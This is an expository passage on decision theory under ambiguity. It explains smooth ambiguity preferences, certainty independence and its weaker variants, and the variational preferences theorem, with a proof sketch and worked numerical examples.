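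The smooth model's main attraction is that it separates information from taste. With maxmin expected utility, a larger set of distributions could reflect either poorer information or more aversion to ambiguity. In the smooth model, μ represents information, and we can hold it fixed while making φ more concave. Klibanoff and colleagues show that her ranking approaches maxmin expected utility over the listed distributions as her ambiguity aversion grows without limit. In the example, the value of the bet on red falls toward 0.2.

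To identify φ and μ, Klibanoff and colleagues assume that we can also observe the decision maker's bets on which distribution is correct. She maximizes expected utility over these bets, but her utility function v may differ from u. The function φ converts u into v, so φ is concave if she is more averse to risk about the correct distribution than to risk from a roulette wheel. Such bets are hard to settle because nobody may ever learn which distribution was correct. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that observable events, such as which of several experts turns out to be best informed, can stand in for the distributions. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) avoids the extra bets by deriving the model from preferences over Anscombe–Aumann acts alone.

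When φ is concave, the preferences are uncertainty averse and have a G. Let ν be another probability over the list, and let x(π) be a possible expected utility under π. Then

G(t, p) = min over ν of sup { φ⁻¹(Σ μ(π)φ(x(π))) : Σ ν(π)x(π) ≤ t },

where the minimum covers every ν for which the listed distributions average to p. If there is no such ν, G is infinite. If ν = μ, the supremum is t, because a concave φ never rewards spread. Other choices of ν can only raise it.

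Two functions φ give simple answers. For φ(x) = −e^(−αx), with α > 0, G(t, p) is t plus 1/α times the lowest relative entropy Σ ν(π) ln(ν(π)/μ(π)) among these ν. This is a variational preference. For the logarithm, G multiplies t by a factor instead, as confidence preferences do. In the urn example, with p now the chance of red, one suitable G is

G(t, p) = 0.3t / √((0.8 − p)(p − 0.2)) for p strictly between 0.2 and 0.8,

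and infinity elsewhere. For the bet on red, the minimum is at p = 0.32, where the expected utility of 0.32 and the factor 1.25 give 0.4, as before. The logarithm requires nonnegative utilities, so utility has a lower bound here and other G's would also work.

That lower bound complicates the separation of information from taste. Since utilities are nonnegative, an act's expected utility under one of the two distributions is at most four times its expected utility under the other, so the chance of red that attains the minimum always lies between 0.32 and 0.68, even though her list contains 0.2 and 0.8. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, study the smallest closed convex set of distributions such that she finds f at least as good as g whenever f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every distribution in the set. With an exponential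 φ and two listed distributions, the set contains all their averages, whatever α is. With power functions and the logarithm, a more concave φ can enlarge the set.

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi illustrate this with a person deciding how much to save. Raising the curvature of φ from 2 to 3 lowers her savings from 78% to 52% of her wealth, but it also enlarges the set of distributions that matter to her choices. If they move the listed distributions closer together to keep that set unchanged, she saves 65%. Under Klibanoff and colleagues' interpretation, the entire drop to 52% is due to taste, since μ is the same, while Ghirardato and Siniscalchi count part of it as a change in perceived ambiguity.

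### What the theorem leaves free

Three people can value a bet on red equally and still react differently when the bet improves. The first uses maxmin expected utility with a chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6. The other two use the smooth model with possible chances of red of 0.2 and 0.8, one with a logarithmic φ and the other with an exponential φ and α = 2.4.

| Utility if red, if black | Expected utility at even odds | Maxmin | Logarithmic φ | Exponential φ |
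|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

All three value the bet at 0.10 below its expected utility at even odds. Adding 1 to utility in both states leaves this discount unchanged for maxmin and the exponential φ, but cuts it to 0.03 for the logarithm. Doubling utility in both states doubles the discount for maxmin and the logarithm, and more than triples it for the exponential. Uncertainty aversion permits all these patterns. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, in the smooth model, φ must be linear or exponential if adding a constant to utility never changes the ranking of acts.

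The size of the discount can determine which act a person chooses. In another of their examples, a person with a logarithmic φ considers two distributions equally likely to be correct. Event A has an 18% chance under both, while event B has a 10% chance under one and a 30% chance under the other. She values a bet on A at 0.18 and a bet on B at √(0.1 × 0.3), or about 0.173, so she prefers A. Both bets then gain a prize worth 100 if a third event occurs. This event cannot occur together with A or B and has a 50% chance under both distributions, so every expected utility rises by 50. She now values the bet on A at 50.18 and the bet on B at just under 50.20, so she switches to B.

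The benefit of hedging may shrink as acts improve, but uncertainty aversion does rule out a switch from liking mixtures to disliking them.

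## Certainty independence and its weaker versions

Uncertainty aversion places few restrictions on how a person's discount for ambiguity changes when an act improves equally in every state, or when its stakes double. Decision theorists add such restrictions by restoring part of the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. These partial versions differ in which third acts they cover and whether the mixing weight may vary.

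### A constant act offers no hedge

Ellsberg's other urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion, shows why full independence is too strong. Suppose a person thinks there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 blue balls and values each bet at its lowest expected utility, with a win worth 1. A bet on red is then worth ⅓, and a bet on blue is worth 0. Suppose each bet is now mixed half and half with a bet on green. The blue and green mixture gives an even chance of winning on 60 of the 90 balls, so it is worth ⅓ whatever the proportion. The red and green mixture is worth only ⅙, because there may be no green balls. She prefers red to blue but the blue and green mixture to the red and green one, because the bet on green does well exactly when the bet on blue does badly, while the bet on red has no ambiguity to offset.

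A constant act cannot have this effect, since it yields the same utility in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore kept independence for mixtures with constant acts only. Certainty independence requires that, for all acts f and g, every constant act x and every weight α strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1−α)x ≽ αg + (1−α)x.

If she mixes each bet half and half with a constant act of utility k, the bet on red is worth ⅙ + k/2 and the bet on blue is worth k/2, so she still prefers the bet on red.

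The axiom does not imply aversion to ambiguity. Someone who values each act at its highest expected utility satisfies it too. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, count Choquet expected utility among the models that satisfy it, and that model allows both aversion to ambiguity and a taste for it.

### Changing the constant and changing the weight

Certainty independence combines two requirements. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, reports a lemma by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini that separates them. The axiom holds if and only if, for all acts f and g, all constant acts x and y, and all weights α and β above 0 and at most 1,

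αf + (1−α)x ≽ αg + (1−α)x implies βf + (1−β)y ≽ βg + (1−β)y.

To see why, suppose certainty independence holds. The ranking on the left then implies f ≽ g, and mixing f and g with y at weight β preserves that ranking. Conversely, setting α = 1 gives one direction of the original definition, and β = 1 gives the other. Certainty independence therefore means that changing the constant, the weight, or both does not change the person's ranking.

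Maccheroni and colleagues accept that the ranking of two mixtures should not depend on which constant is mixed in, but question whether it should also be independent of the constant's weight. Suppose a decision maker chooses between an ambiguous act f and a constant act g. She may choose g because f exposes her to too much ambiguity. If both are mixed with a constant x that has a weight of 99%, little ambiguity remains, and she may prefer the mixture that contains f. This reversal does not come from hedging, so the argument that constants offer no hedge does not rule it out.

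Weak certainty independence therefore keeps the weight fixed. Take any acts f and g, any constant acts x and y, and any weight α strictly between 0 and 1. If the decision maker's ranking is

αf + (1−α)x ≽ αg + (1−α)x,

then it must stay the same when y replaces x in both mixtures:

αf + (1−α)y ≽ αg + (1−α)y.

Despite its name, this axiom allows mixing with a constant to reverse the ranking of f and g. A decision maker may prefer g to f and still prefer the mixture with f to the mixture with g at α = ½, provided she does so for every constant.

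Fixing the weight weakens the axiom only because x and y must be constant. Suppose instead that they could be any acts, and that f ∼ g but ½f + ½h ≻ ½g + ½h for some act h. Replacing h with f gives f ≻ ½f + ½g, and replacing it with g gives ½f + ½g ≻ g. Together these imply f ≻ g, contradicting f ∼ g. Mixing with equal weights must therefore preserve indifference, and repeated halving and continuity extend this to all weights, which gives full independence. Under weak certainty independence, this argument works only if f and g are constant, and it then yields risk independence.

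This argument assumes a complete ranking. In *Independence and Variational Bewley Preferences*, Bastianello, Faro and Teles (2020) study a model in which some acts may not be comparable. They find that it satisfies a weaker form of independence, which they call "independence for constant weights."

Worst independence does the opposite: it fixes the constant and allows the weight to change. Let x₀ now stand for a worst consequence, one that is no better than any other. The axiom requires that, for all acts f and g and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

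f ∼ g implies αf + (1−α)x₀ ∼ αg + (1−α)x₀.

Mixing an act with a good constant act gives the decision maker some protection against bad outcomes, which may make the remaining ambiguity easier to accept, whereas mixing it with the worst consequence only lowers the stakes. *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2008) allows for this difference with confidence preferences, under which an act's value is the minimum, over distributions, of its expected utility divided by her confidence in the distribution.

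Given the basic axioms, full independence implies certainty independence, which implies both weak certainty independence and worst independence. Neither of these two weaker axioms implies the other. Weak certainty independence implies risk independence, but worst independence does not, because it covers only mixtures with a single lottery. Theories that use worst independence assume risk independence separately.

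| Axiom | What may change without affecting the ranking | Property of I | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | The weight and the act mixed in, constant or not | Weighted average | Expected utility |
| Certainty independence | The weight and the constant | Translation invariance and positive homogeneity | Maxmin expected utility |
| Weak certainty independence | The constant | Translation invariance | Variational preferences |
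| Worst independence | The weight, in mixtures with the worst consequence | Positive homogeneity | Confidence preferences |
| Risk independence | The weight and the constant, if f and g are also constant | None | Uncertainty averse preferences in general |

### What the axioms do to I

The third column follows from the fact that mixing acts averages their utility profiles. Assume first that utility has no upper or lower bound.

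**Weak certainty independence gives translation invariance.** Let a be any utility profile with value m = I(a). Choose an act f with profile 2a, a constant act z with utility 2m, and a constant act x with utility 0. Then ½f + ½x has profile a and ½z + ½x has utility m, so she is indifferent between them. Now replace x by a constant act y with utility 2k. By the axiom she is still indifferent, and the two mixtures now have the profile a + k and the utility m + k. Hence

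I(a + k) = I(a) + k.

(If utility is bounded, the same argument with weights close to 1 gives small shifts that add up to k.) Conversely, if I is translation invariant, a constant x with weight 1−α adds (1−α)u(x) to the value of each mixture. Replacing x with another constant therefore changes both values by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

**Worst independence gives positive homogeneity.** Set the utility of the worst consequence to 0. If f has profile a, then f is as good as its certainty equivalent, which has utility I(a). Mixing both with the worst consequence multiplies their utilities by α, and the axiom says that they remain equally good. Therefore

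I(αa) = αI(a).

Applying this equation to the profile γa with α = 1/γ gives the result for a factor γ above 1. Conversely, under homogeneity the values of f and g change by the same factor, so if the two acts were equally good, they remain so.

**Certainty independence gives both.** Mix f and its certainty equivalent with a constant act of utility k. The two mixtures are equally good, so

I(αa + (1−α)k) = αI(a) + (1−α)k.

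Setting k = 0 gives homogeneity. Gilboa and Schmeidler get translation invariance by writing a + k as the even mixture of 2a and 2k. Its value is ½I(2a) + k, which equals I(a) + k by homogeneity. Conversely, translation invariance and homogeneity together imply the original equation, so a person who satisfies both weaker axioms satisfies certainty independence.

With two states, translation invariance makes each of her indifference curves a copy of the others, moved along the diagonal on which both states have equal utility. Homogeneity makes each curve a scaled copy of the others, measured from the worst consequence. Under certainty independence, if a profile a has the value k, so does every mixture of a with the constant profile k. Each curve therefore consists of two straight pieces that meet on the diagonal, possibly with different slopes.

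The split between the two requirements also appears outside the Anscombe–Aumann framework. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2026) allows people to distort known probabilities, and combines amounts of utility instead of blending chances. Its two requirements use a third prospect with known odds, whose payoffs rise and fall together with those of the two prospects being compared. If adding the third prospect to both never changes their ranking, the result is a generalization of variational preferences. If mixing both with it never changes their ranking, the result is a generalization of maxmin expected utility.

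### A reversal when the stakes shrink

A small example shows how someone can satisfy weak certainty independence and violate the stronger axiom. There are two states, p is the probability of the first, and the cost is 2(p−½)². The value of a profile is therefore

I(a₁, a₂) = min over p of { pa₁ + (1−p)a₂ + 2(p−½)² }.

Let d = a₁ − a₂. Expected utility equals the average of a₁ and a₂ plus (p−½)d, so we minimize (p−½)d + 2(p−½)². If d is between −2 and 2, the minimum is at the probability p = ½ − d/4, and the value is the average of the two utilities minus d²/8. If the gap is larger, the minimizing distribution puts all its weight on the worse state, where 2(p−½)² = ½, so the value is the lower utility plus ½.

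Suppose she chooses between the profile (10, 0) and a sure utility of 2. The gap is 10, so the profile is worth 0 + ½ = 0.5, and she takes the sure option. Mixing both options with a constant act of utility 0, with weight 1/10 on the original options, changes the choice to one between (1, 0) and a sure 0.2. The profile is now worth ½ − ⅛ = 0.375, so she takes it. Certainty independence rules out this reversal, and so does worst independence if 0 is the utility of the worst consequence.

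The next table shows other weights. Its last column gives the ambiguity discount as a share of the profile's expected utility at even odds.

| Weight on the original options | Uncertain option | Its value | Sure option | Choice | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | Sure | 90% |
| ½ | (5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | Sure | 80% |
| ¼ | (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | 60% |
| 1/10 | (1, 0) | 0.375 | 0.2 | Uncertain | 25% |
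| 1/100 | (0.1, 0) | 0.049 | 0.02 | Uncertain | 2.5% |

The discount shrinks because moving p away from ½ lowers expected utility in proportion to the stakes, while the cost of the move stays the same. When the stakes are low, the cost of a distribution far from even odds exceeds the reduction in expected utility. The minimum is at p = 0.475 for (0.1, 0), compared with p = 0 for (10, 0). Maccheroni and colleagues make this point about mixtures that are almost constant. With maxmin expected utility, the discount would be the same share in every row, because every cost is either zero or infinite and so the minimizing distribution does not depend on the stakes.

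Which stakes count as low depends on the cost function. If the cost were 100 times as high, the person would be indifferent between (250, 0) and a sure 50, instead of between (2.5, 0) and a sure 0.5.

Adding any constant k to both options in every state does not change either of her choices, as weak certainty independence requires. The first choice is then between values of 0.5 + k and 2 + k, and the second is between 0.375 + k and 0.2 + k.

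### Constant aversion, in units of utility

Economists describe attitudes to risk in similar terms. A person has constant absolute risk aversion if adding the same amount of money to every outcome never changes which gambles she accepts, and constant relative risk aversion if multiplying every outcome by the same factor never does. Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testable Implications of Translation Invariance and Homotheticity*, derive a condition on observable choices for each of these two cases and for each of variational and maxmin preferences.

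The terms "absolute" and "relative" refer to changes in utility when applied to ambiguity. Simon Grant and Ben Polak call a person's ambiguity aversion constant in the absolute sense if she satisfies weak certainty independence whenever g is constant. According to Xue, they prove that this condition is as strong as the full axiom when the other axioms hold. The proof of translation invariance above shows why, since it compared f only with the constant act z. Fabbri and colleagues define constant relative ambiguity aversion by comparing an act with a constant act when both are mixed with the worst consequence. They find that this property is equivalent to worst independence, given the basic axioms and risk independence. Certainty independence implies that aversion is constant in both senses.

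With variational preferences, relative aversion can rise with the stakes but never fall. Their I is concave and I(0) = 0, so for any γ between 0 and 1,

I(γa) ≥ γI(a) + (1−γ)I(0) = γI(a).

Someone who prefers an uncertain act to a constant one therefore still does so after both shrink by the same factor, and only the opposite switch, as in the table, is possible. Confidence preferences are homogeneous and concave. For k ≥ 0 they satisfy

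I(a + k) = 2I(½a + ½k) ≥ I(a) + k,

so a rise in utility across all states can only make an uncertain act more attractive relative to a constant one.

These results do not carry over to money unless utility is linear in money. Suppose the person with the quadratic cost has a utility equal to the square root of her dollars. A bet that pays $100 in the first state and nothing in the second has the utility profile (10, 0). It is worth 0.5 in utility, or 25 cents, so she prefers a sure $4. Now suppose she also receives $10,000 in either state. The bet then yields $10,100 or $10,000, with utilities of about 100.5 and 100, and is worth $10,043.70 to her, so she prefers it to a sure $10,004. Her choices still satisfy weak certainty independence because the extra $10,000 raises utility by different amounts in the two states, which cuts the gap between them from 10 to about 0.5.

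Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects*, ask the question in terms of money instead, and call a person decreasingly ambiguity averse if she becomes less ambiguity averse as she becomes richer. But wealth may also change her attitude to known odds. In the example, the same bet at known even odds would be worth $25 to her at first and $49.94 after the gift, so only part of the change in her behavior has to do with ambiguity. According to Fabbri and colleagues, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that anyone whose ambiguity aversion consistently rises, falls or stays constant with wealth must have constant absolute risk aversion. Measuring changes in utility avoids this restriction, but an observer must then know u to check the axiom.

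A risk-neutral person's utility can be measured in dollars. Xue describes an urn with 33 red balls and 67 that are black or yellow. Every bet pays t dollars, plus $100 if the chosen color comes up. If a risk-neutral person prefers betting on red to betting on black when t is 0, weak certainty independence requires her to prefer red when t is 10,000 too. Xue finds it plausible that a guaranteed $10,000 would make her more willing to bet on black, and relaxes the axiom to allow her to switch.

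## Uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence together: the variational theorem

Uncertainty aversion makes the certainty equivalent functional I quasiconcave, and weak certainty independence makes it translation invariant. Maccheroni and colleagues proved that these two axioms, added to the basic ones, are exactly what the variational formula requires. Their theorem has six axioms:

1. weak order
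2. monotonicity
3. mixture continuity
4. nondegeneracy
5. weak certainty independence
6. uncertainty aversion

A decision maker satisfies all six if and only if there are a nonconstant affine utility function u and a convex, lower semicontinuous and grounded cost function c such that

V(f) = min over p of { expected utility of f under p + c(p) }

ranks all acts as she does. Risk independence is not on the list because weak certainty independence implies it. The theorem also holds when utility is bounded, whereas the earlier derivation of c from G assumed that it was not.

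A cost function is grounded if its minimum over all distributions is zero. Lower semicontinuity again ensures that some distribution attains the minimum in the formula, and convexity means that the cost of an average of two distributions is at most the corresponding average of their costs.

None of these conditions restricts her choices. Adding 3 to every cost would raise the value of every act by 3 without changing the ranking. Now suppose a 40% and a 60% chance of red have zero cost and every other chance has infinite cost. This cost function is not convex, but giving the chances in between zero cost as well would not lower any minimum, because expected utility changes linearly with the chance of red. The three conditions only select a well-behaved cost function from those that produce the same ranking. Strzalecki describes them as very weak, which is why the variational family is so broad.

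### Why the formula satisfies the axioms

V assigns a number to every act, so the ranking is complete and transitive. If f does at least as well as g in every state, its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution, so V(f) is at least V(g). If the utility in each state changes by at most ε, then every expected utility changes by at most ε, and so does V, which gives mixture continuity. For a constant act, V equals the act's utility, and u is not constant, so she strictly prefers some act to another.

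Replacing x by y in the mixture αf + (1−α)x adds (1−α)(u(y) − u(x)) to its total under every distribution, so the minimum changes by the same amount. The value of αg + (1−α)x also changes by that amount, so the ranking of the two mixtures stays the same, as weak certainty independence requires. V is concave in the utility profile, as we saw earlier, which implies uncertainty aversion.

### From the axioms to the formula

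The other direction is harder to prove. According to Ball (2023), in *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations*, the original proof spans two papers and relies on quite abstract mathematics. Ball's proof needs only the Hahn–Banach theorem, which provides separating hyperplanes even with infinitely many states.

The functions u and I come from the basic axioms and risk independence, as before, and we already know that weak certainty independence makes I translation invariant. If utility is bounded, scale u so that 0 lies inside its range. The earlier argument then works with any weight α in place of ½, and for every profile a and every utility level k in the range it gives

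I(αa + (1−α)k) = I(αa) + (1−α)k.

**Quasiconcavity becomes concavity.** Take two profiles with I(a) ≥ I(b), and let k = I(a) − I(b). By translation invariance, the profile b + k has the same value as a. Quasiconcavity then implies that a mixture of the two is worth at least I(a):

I(αa + (1−α)(b + k)) ≥ I(a).

The mixture on the left is αa + (1−α)b with (1−α)k added in every state, so its value is I(αa + (1−α)b) + (1−α)k. Subtracting (1−α)k from both sides gives

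I(αa + (1−α)b) ≥ I(a) − (1−α)k = αI(a) + (1−α)I(b),

which is concavity.

The earlier functional that was quasiconcave but not concave shows why the subtraction needs translation invariance. It assigned 0.5 to (0, 1), 2 to (0, 5) and 1 to their even mixture (0, 3), which is less than the average of 1.25. Adding 1.5 to both utilities in (0, 1) gives (1.5, 2.5), which is worth 2, the same as (0, 5). The even mixture of (1.5, 2.5) and (0, 5) is (0.75, 3.75), which is worth 2.125, so it satisfies quasiconcavity, which requires at least 2. Subtracting 0.75 in each state gives (0, 3) again. Translation invariance would make the value fall by 0.75 to 1.375, which is above the average, but under this functional it falls by 1.125 to 1.

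When utility is bounded, adding k to b may require a consequence better than any that exists. Ball avoids this problem by first shrinking both profiles slightly toward 0, which leaves room for small shifts. Ball then proves the inequality for profiles whose values are close together. By continuity, I is concave on every short stretch of the line between the two shrunken profiles, and therefore on the whole line between them. Letting the shrinkage go to zero gives the result for the original profiles.

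**Concavity gives the cost function.** Write E_p(a) for the expected utility of the profile a under p. A concave function of one variable never rises above its tangent lines. Likewise, at any profile a there are weights w(s), one for each state, such that

I(b) ≤ I(a) + Σ w(s)(b(s) − a(s)) for every profile b.

These weights turn out to be probabilities. Let b differ from a only in having more utility in state s. By monotonicity I(b) is at least I(a), so w(s) cannot be negative. Now let b = a + k. Translation invariance makes the left side I(a) + k, so k ≤ kΣw(s). This has to hold for positive and negative k alike, which is possible only if the weights sum to 1. (If a contains the best or worst possible utility, a limiting argument replaces the tangent.)

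Call this distribution p and rearrange the inequality:

I(b) − E_p(b) ≤ I(a) − E_p(a) for every profile b.

So of all profiles, a has the largest gap between its value and its expected utility under p. This suggests defining the cost of any distribution as the largest such gap:

c(p) = sup over b of { I(b) − E_p(b) }.

In terms of acts, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues write the cost of p as the supremum, over all acts f, of u(x_f) minus the expected utility of f under p, where x_f is the certainty equivalent of f. A high cost means the decision maker values some act far above its expected utility under p, so p has little influence on how she values that act.

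By this definition, E_p(a) + c(p) is at least I(a) for every p. The distribution we found at a makes the two sides equal, so I(a) is the minimum. It remains to check the conditions on c. A constant profile has a gap of zero under every distribution, so no cost is negative. For the profile that is 0 in every state, the formula gives a lowest cost of I(0) = 0. For each b, the gap I(b) − E_p(b) is linear and continuous in p. Since c is the supremum of these gaps, it is convex and lower semicontinuous.

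The last part of the proof uses only properties of I, so it applies however those properties are derived. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) derives a concave, monotone and translation-invariant functional in a theory of choice over time. It then uses the variational theorem to obtain two cost functions, one for entire sequences of states and one for the next state alone.

### A worked example

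Suppose again that there are two states, that p is the probability of the first, and that c(p) = 2(p−½)². Consider the profile (1.6, 0.4). Its expected utility is 0.4 + 1.2p, so we have to minimize

0.4 + 1.2p + 2(p−½)².

The derivative, 1.2 + 4(p−½), is zero at p = 0.2. Some nearby distributions confirm that this is the minimum:

| p | Expected utility | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
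| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The profile is worth 0.82. This agrees with the earlier formula for this cost function, the average of the two utilities minus d²/8, where d is the difference between them. Here the formula gives 1 − 1.44/8 = 0.82.

Conversely, we can recover the cost of p = 0.2 from her values. If a profile's utilities differ by d, for d between −2 and 2, its value is d²/8 below the average and its expected utility under p = 0.2 is 0.3d below the average. The gap between them is therefore 0.3d − d²/8. It is 0.10 at d = 0.4, reaches its maximum of 0.18 at d = 1.2, and falls back to 0.10 at d = 2. Larger differences do not give a larger gap, so c(0.2) = 0.18, as expected. The profile (1.6, 0.4), where p = 0.2 attained the minimum, has this difference of 1.2.

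The minimizing distribution also describes how she trades off small changes in utility. If the first utility rises from 1.6 to 1.7, the value rises by about 0.019, close to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. For small changes around this profile, she chooses much like an expected utility maximizer who gives the first state a probability of 0.2. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say that such distributions "rationalize" her preferences at a given act, and the distributions vary from act to act.

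The example also shows what monotonicity contributes. With even odds, the variance of a two-state profile is d²/4, so the average minus d²/8 is the mean minus half the variance. This is a form of the mean-variance criterion, which the economists Harry Markowitz and James Tobin applied to investments. *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2004), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, lists mean-variance preferences as a special case. The criterion is concave, continuous and translation invariant for every profile, but it is not always monotone. It assigns the profile (10, 0) a value of 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, which is lower than the value of 0 it assigns to getting 0 in both states.

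The tangent at (10, 0) explains this result. Its weights are −2 and 3, which sum to 1 but are not probabilities, and the minimum of 10p + 2(p−½)² over all real numbers p is −7.5, at p = −2. The variational formula allows only values of p from 0 to 1, so its minimum is 0.5, at p = 0. The two criteria agree as long as the utilities differ by at most 2.

### What fails without each axiom

Someone who likes ambiguity can satisfy every axiom except uncertainty aversion. Suppose she subtracts the same quadratic cost and takes the highest total:

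I(a₁, a₂) = max over p of { pa₁ + (1−p)a₂ − 2(p−½)² }.

This functional is monotone, continuous and translation invariant. She values a bet on the first state, (1, 0), at 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 and a bet on the second state at the same amount, but she values their even mixture at only 0.5. Any variational formula that matches these two values must value the mixture at 0.625 or more, so no cost function can reproduce her choices. If we compute c for her, it is infinite for every distribution, as G was for the person who valued each act at its highest expected utility.

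A weaker formula survives without uncertainty aversion. Assume that utility is unbounded, take any profiles a and b, and let k be the lowest of the differences a(s) − b(s). In every state, a gives at least as much utility as b + k. Hence I(a) ≥ I(b) + k, with equality if b = a. Since k is also the lowest expected difference over all distributions,

I(a) = max over b of min over p of { E_p(a) + I(b) − E_p(b) }.

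Each profile b contributes a cost, I(b) − E_p(b), which may be negative. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) represents preferences that satisfy certainty independence in a similar way, by taking the variational minimum for each cost function in a set and then choosing the highest result. If we instead minimize over p last, the highest of the costs I(b) − E_p(b) is c(p), and we get the variational formula. Changing the order can raise the result, as it does for the person who likes ambiguity, but uncertainty aversion guarantees that both orders give the same result.

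The earlier smooth model, with a logarithmic φ and two equally likely chances of red, 0.2 and 0.8, describes a person who violates only weak certainty independence. Adding 1 to both utilities in the profile (1, 0) reduces her discount for ambiguity, which cannot happen under any variational formula.

Her functional happens to be concave, so it has tangents, but their weights are not always probabilities. At (1, 0) the weights are 0.4 and 0.85, which sum to 1.25. Applied to her values, the formula for c gives a cost of zero for even odds and an infinite cost for all other odds. With that c, she would maximize expected utility at even odds and value the bet on red at 0.5, so she would no longer be ambiguity averse.

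### Infinitely many states

The distributions in the theorem need only be finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. The difference matters only if there are infinitely many states. For example, if the state is a positive whole number, some finitely additive distribution assigns probability 0 to each number but probability 1 to the set of all of them. Under this distribution, the state exceeds any given number with probability 1.

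Maccheroni and colleagues exclude such distributions with an additional axiom, weak monotone continuity. It applies to two acts with f ≻ g, a constant act x, and a sequence of events E₁, E₂, …, each contained in the one before, with no state common to all of them. It requires that, for some n, the act that yields x on Eₙ and agrees with f elsewhere is still strictly better than g. Strzalecki reports that this confines the cost function to countably additive distributions.

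When utility has no lower bound, it is easy to see why. Let f and g be constant acts with utilities 1 and 0, and let x have the utility −K. Suppose some distribution p has a finite cost and gives every Eₙ a probability of at least ε. Replacing f by x on Eₙ then leaves an act worth at most

1 − (K + 1)ε + c(p).

If K is large enough, this is below 0 for every n, so she prefers g however small Eₙ becomes, which violates the axiom. The probabilities of these events must therefore shrink to zero under every distribution with a finite cost, which is equivalent to countable additivity.

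With finitely many states, the axiom holds automatically, because the events are eventually empty. With infinitely many, it rules out someone who refuses to risk a catastrophe on Eₙ no matter how large n is. In this respect it resembles mixture continuity.

### A game against Nature

Strzalecki describes an interpretation of the formula as a game. The decision maker first chooses an act. "Nature," an imaginary opponent who wants her to do badly, then chooses the distribution p but has to pay c(p) to use it. The game is zero-sum, so the payment goes to the decision maker, and the formula adds it to her expected utility. With maxmin expected utility, Nature can use any distribution in a given set without paying, and none outside it. With expected utility, Nature can use only one distribution. Under the quadratic cost, Nature pays for more extreme distributions when the stakes are higher.

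The order of moves matters if the decision maker must choose one of the two bets. With the quadratic cost, Nature responds to a bet on the first state by choosing p = ¼ and to a bet on the second by choosing p = ¾. Either bet is then worth ¼ + ⅛ = 0.375. If Nature had to choose before seeing the bet, its best choice would be p = ½, and the decision maker would get 0.5. If she can also choose an even mixture of the two bets, she can secure 0.5 even when she moves first. More generally, the minimax theorem implies that the order of moves does not affect what she can secure when she can choose any mixture of the available acts.

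The game helps readers remember the formula, but the theorem does not establish that anyone thinks this way. The axioms concern only a person's ranking of acts, and the formula reproduces that ranking whatever process led to it. If the two states are the colors of a ball drawn from an urn, someone who took the game literally would have to believe that the urn's contents depend on which bet she places, even though in an experiment the urn has usually been filled before she chooses.

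*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* offers a different interpretation. The decision maker has a set of models she considers meaningful, and the cost of a distribution is its distance from the nearest of them. All other distributions are "statistical artifacts" that help her assess what would happen if every model in the set were wrong. She need not think that an opponent will choose one of these distributions, or even that any of them could plausibly be true.

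The formula also has an interpretation as a guarantee. Because V(f) is the lowest total,

expected utility of f under p ≥ V(f) − c(p) for every p,

and V(f) is the highest number for which this holds. In the worked example, the profile (1.6, 0.4) is sure to have an expected utility of at least 0.82 if the odds are even, and at least 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 if p = 0.2. Choosing the act with the highest V therefore gives her the best guarantee of this kind. She accepts a weaker guarantee under distributions with a higher cost.

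*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) applies the same idea to statistics, with losses in place of utilities. In one example, a researcher estimates the average effect of a treatment from a randomized trial. In her model, participants are a random sample of the population, and each has an even chance of receiving the treatment. But recruiters may have sampled too many friends of early participants, or staff may have been more likely to treat people who were doing badly. For each possible true effect, she takes the expected loss under every distribution the data might have, subtracts a penalty that is zero for the distribution implied by her model, and finds the highest result. She then takes the highest of these values over all possible effects. Andrews and colleagues point out that choosing an estimator to minimize this number minimizes an upper bound on its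 expected loss, a bound that loosens by exactly the penalty as the data depart from the model.

A person might also consider only the even-odds distribution. If she subtracts half the variance of each act's utilities from their mean, she ranks all acts whose utilities differ by at most 2 exactly as someone using the quadratic cost would. We couldn't tell from her choices among those acts whether she was imagining a hostile opponent, looking for a guarantee or just avoiding variance.

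## Which further axioms give which formula

The variational theorem assumes both uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence. Strengthening, replacing or dropping one of these axioms gives several other well-known criteria. As before, E_p(a) is the expected utility of the profile a under the distribution p.

### Certainty independence turns the cost into a set

If variational preferences also satisfy certainty independence, then I is positively homogeneous. The cost c(p) is the largest gap I(b) − E_p(b) that any profile b produces. If some profile b has a positive gap, then γb has a gap γ times as large, and c(p) is infinite because γ can be as large as we like. If no profile has a positive gap, c(p) is zero. (When utility is bounded, we first use homogeneity to extend I to larger profiles.) The set C of distributions with zero cost is closed and convex because c is lower semicontinuous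 and convex, so the criterion is maxmin expected utility over C.

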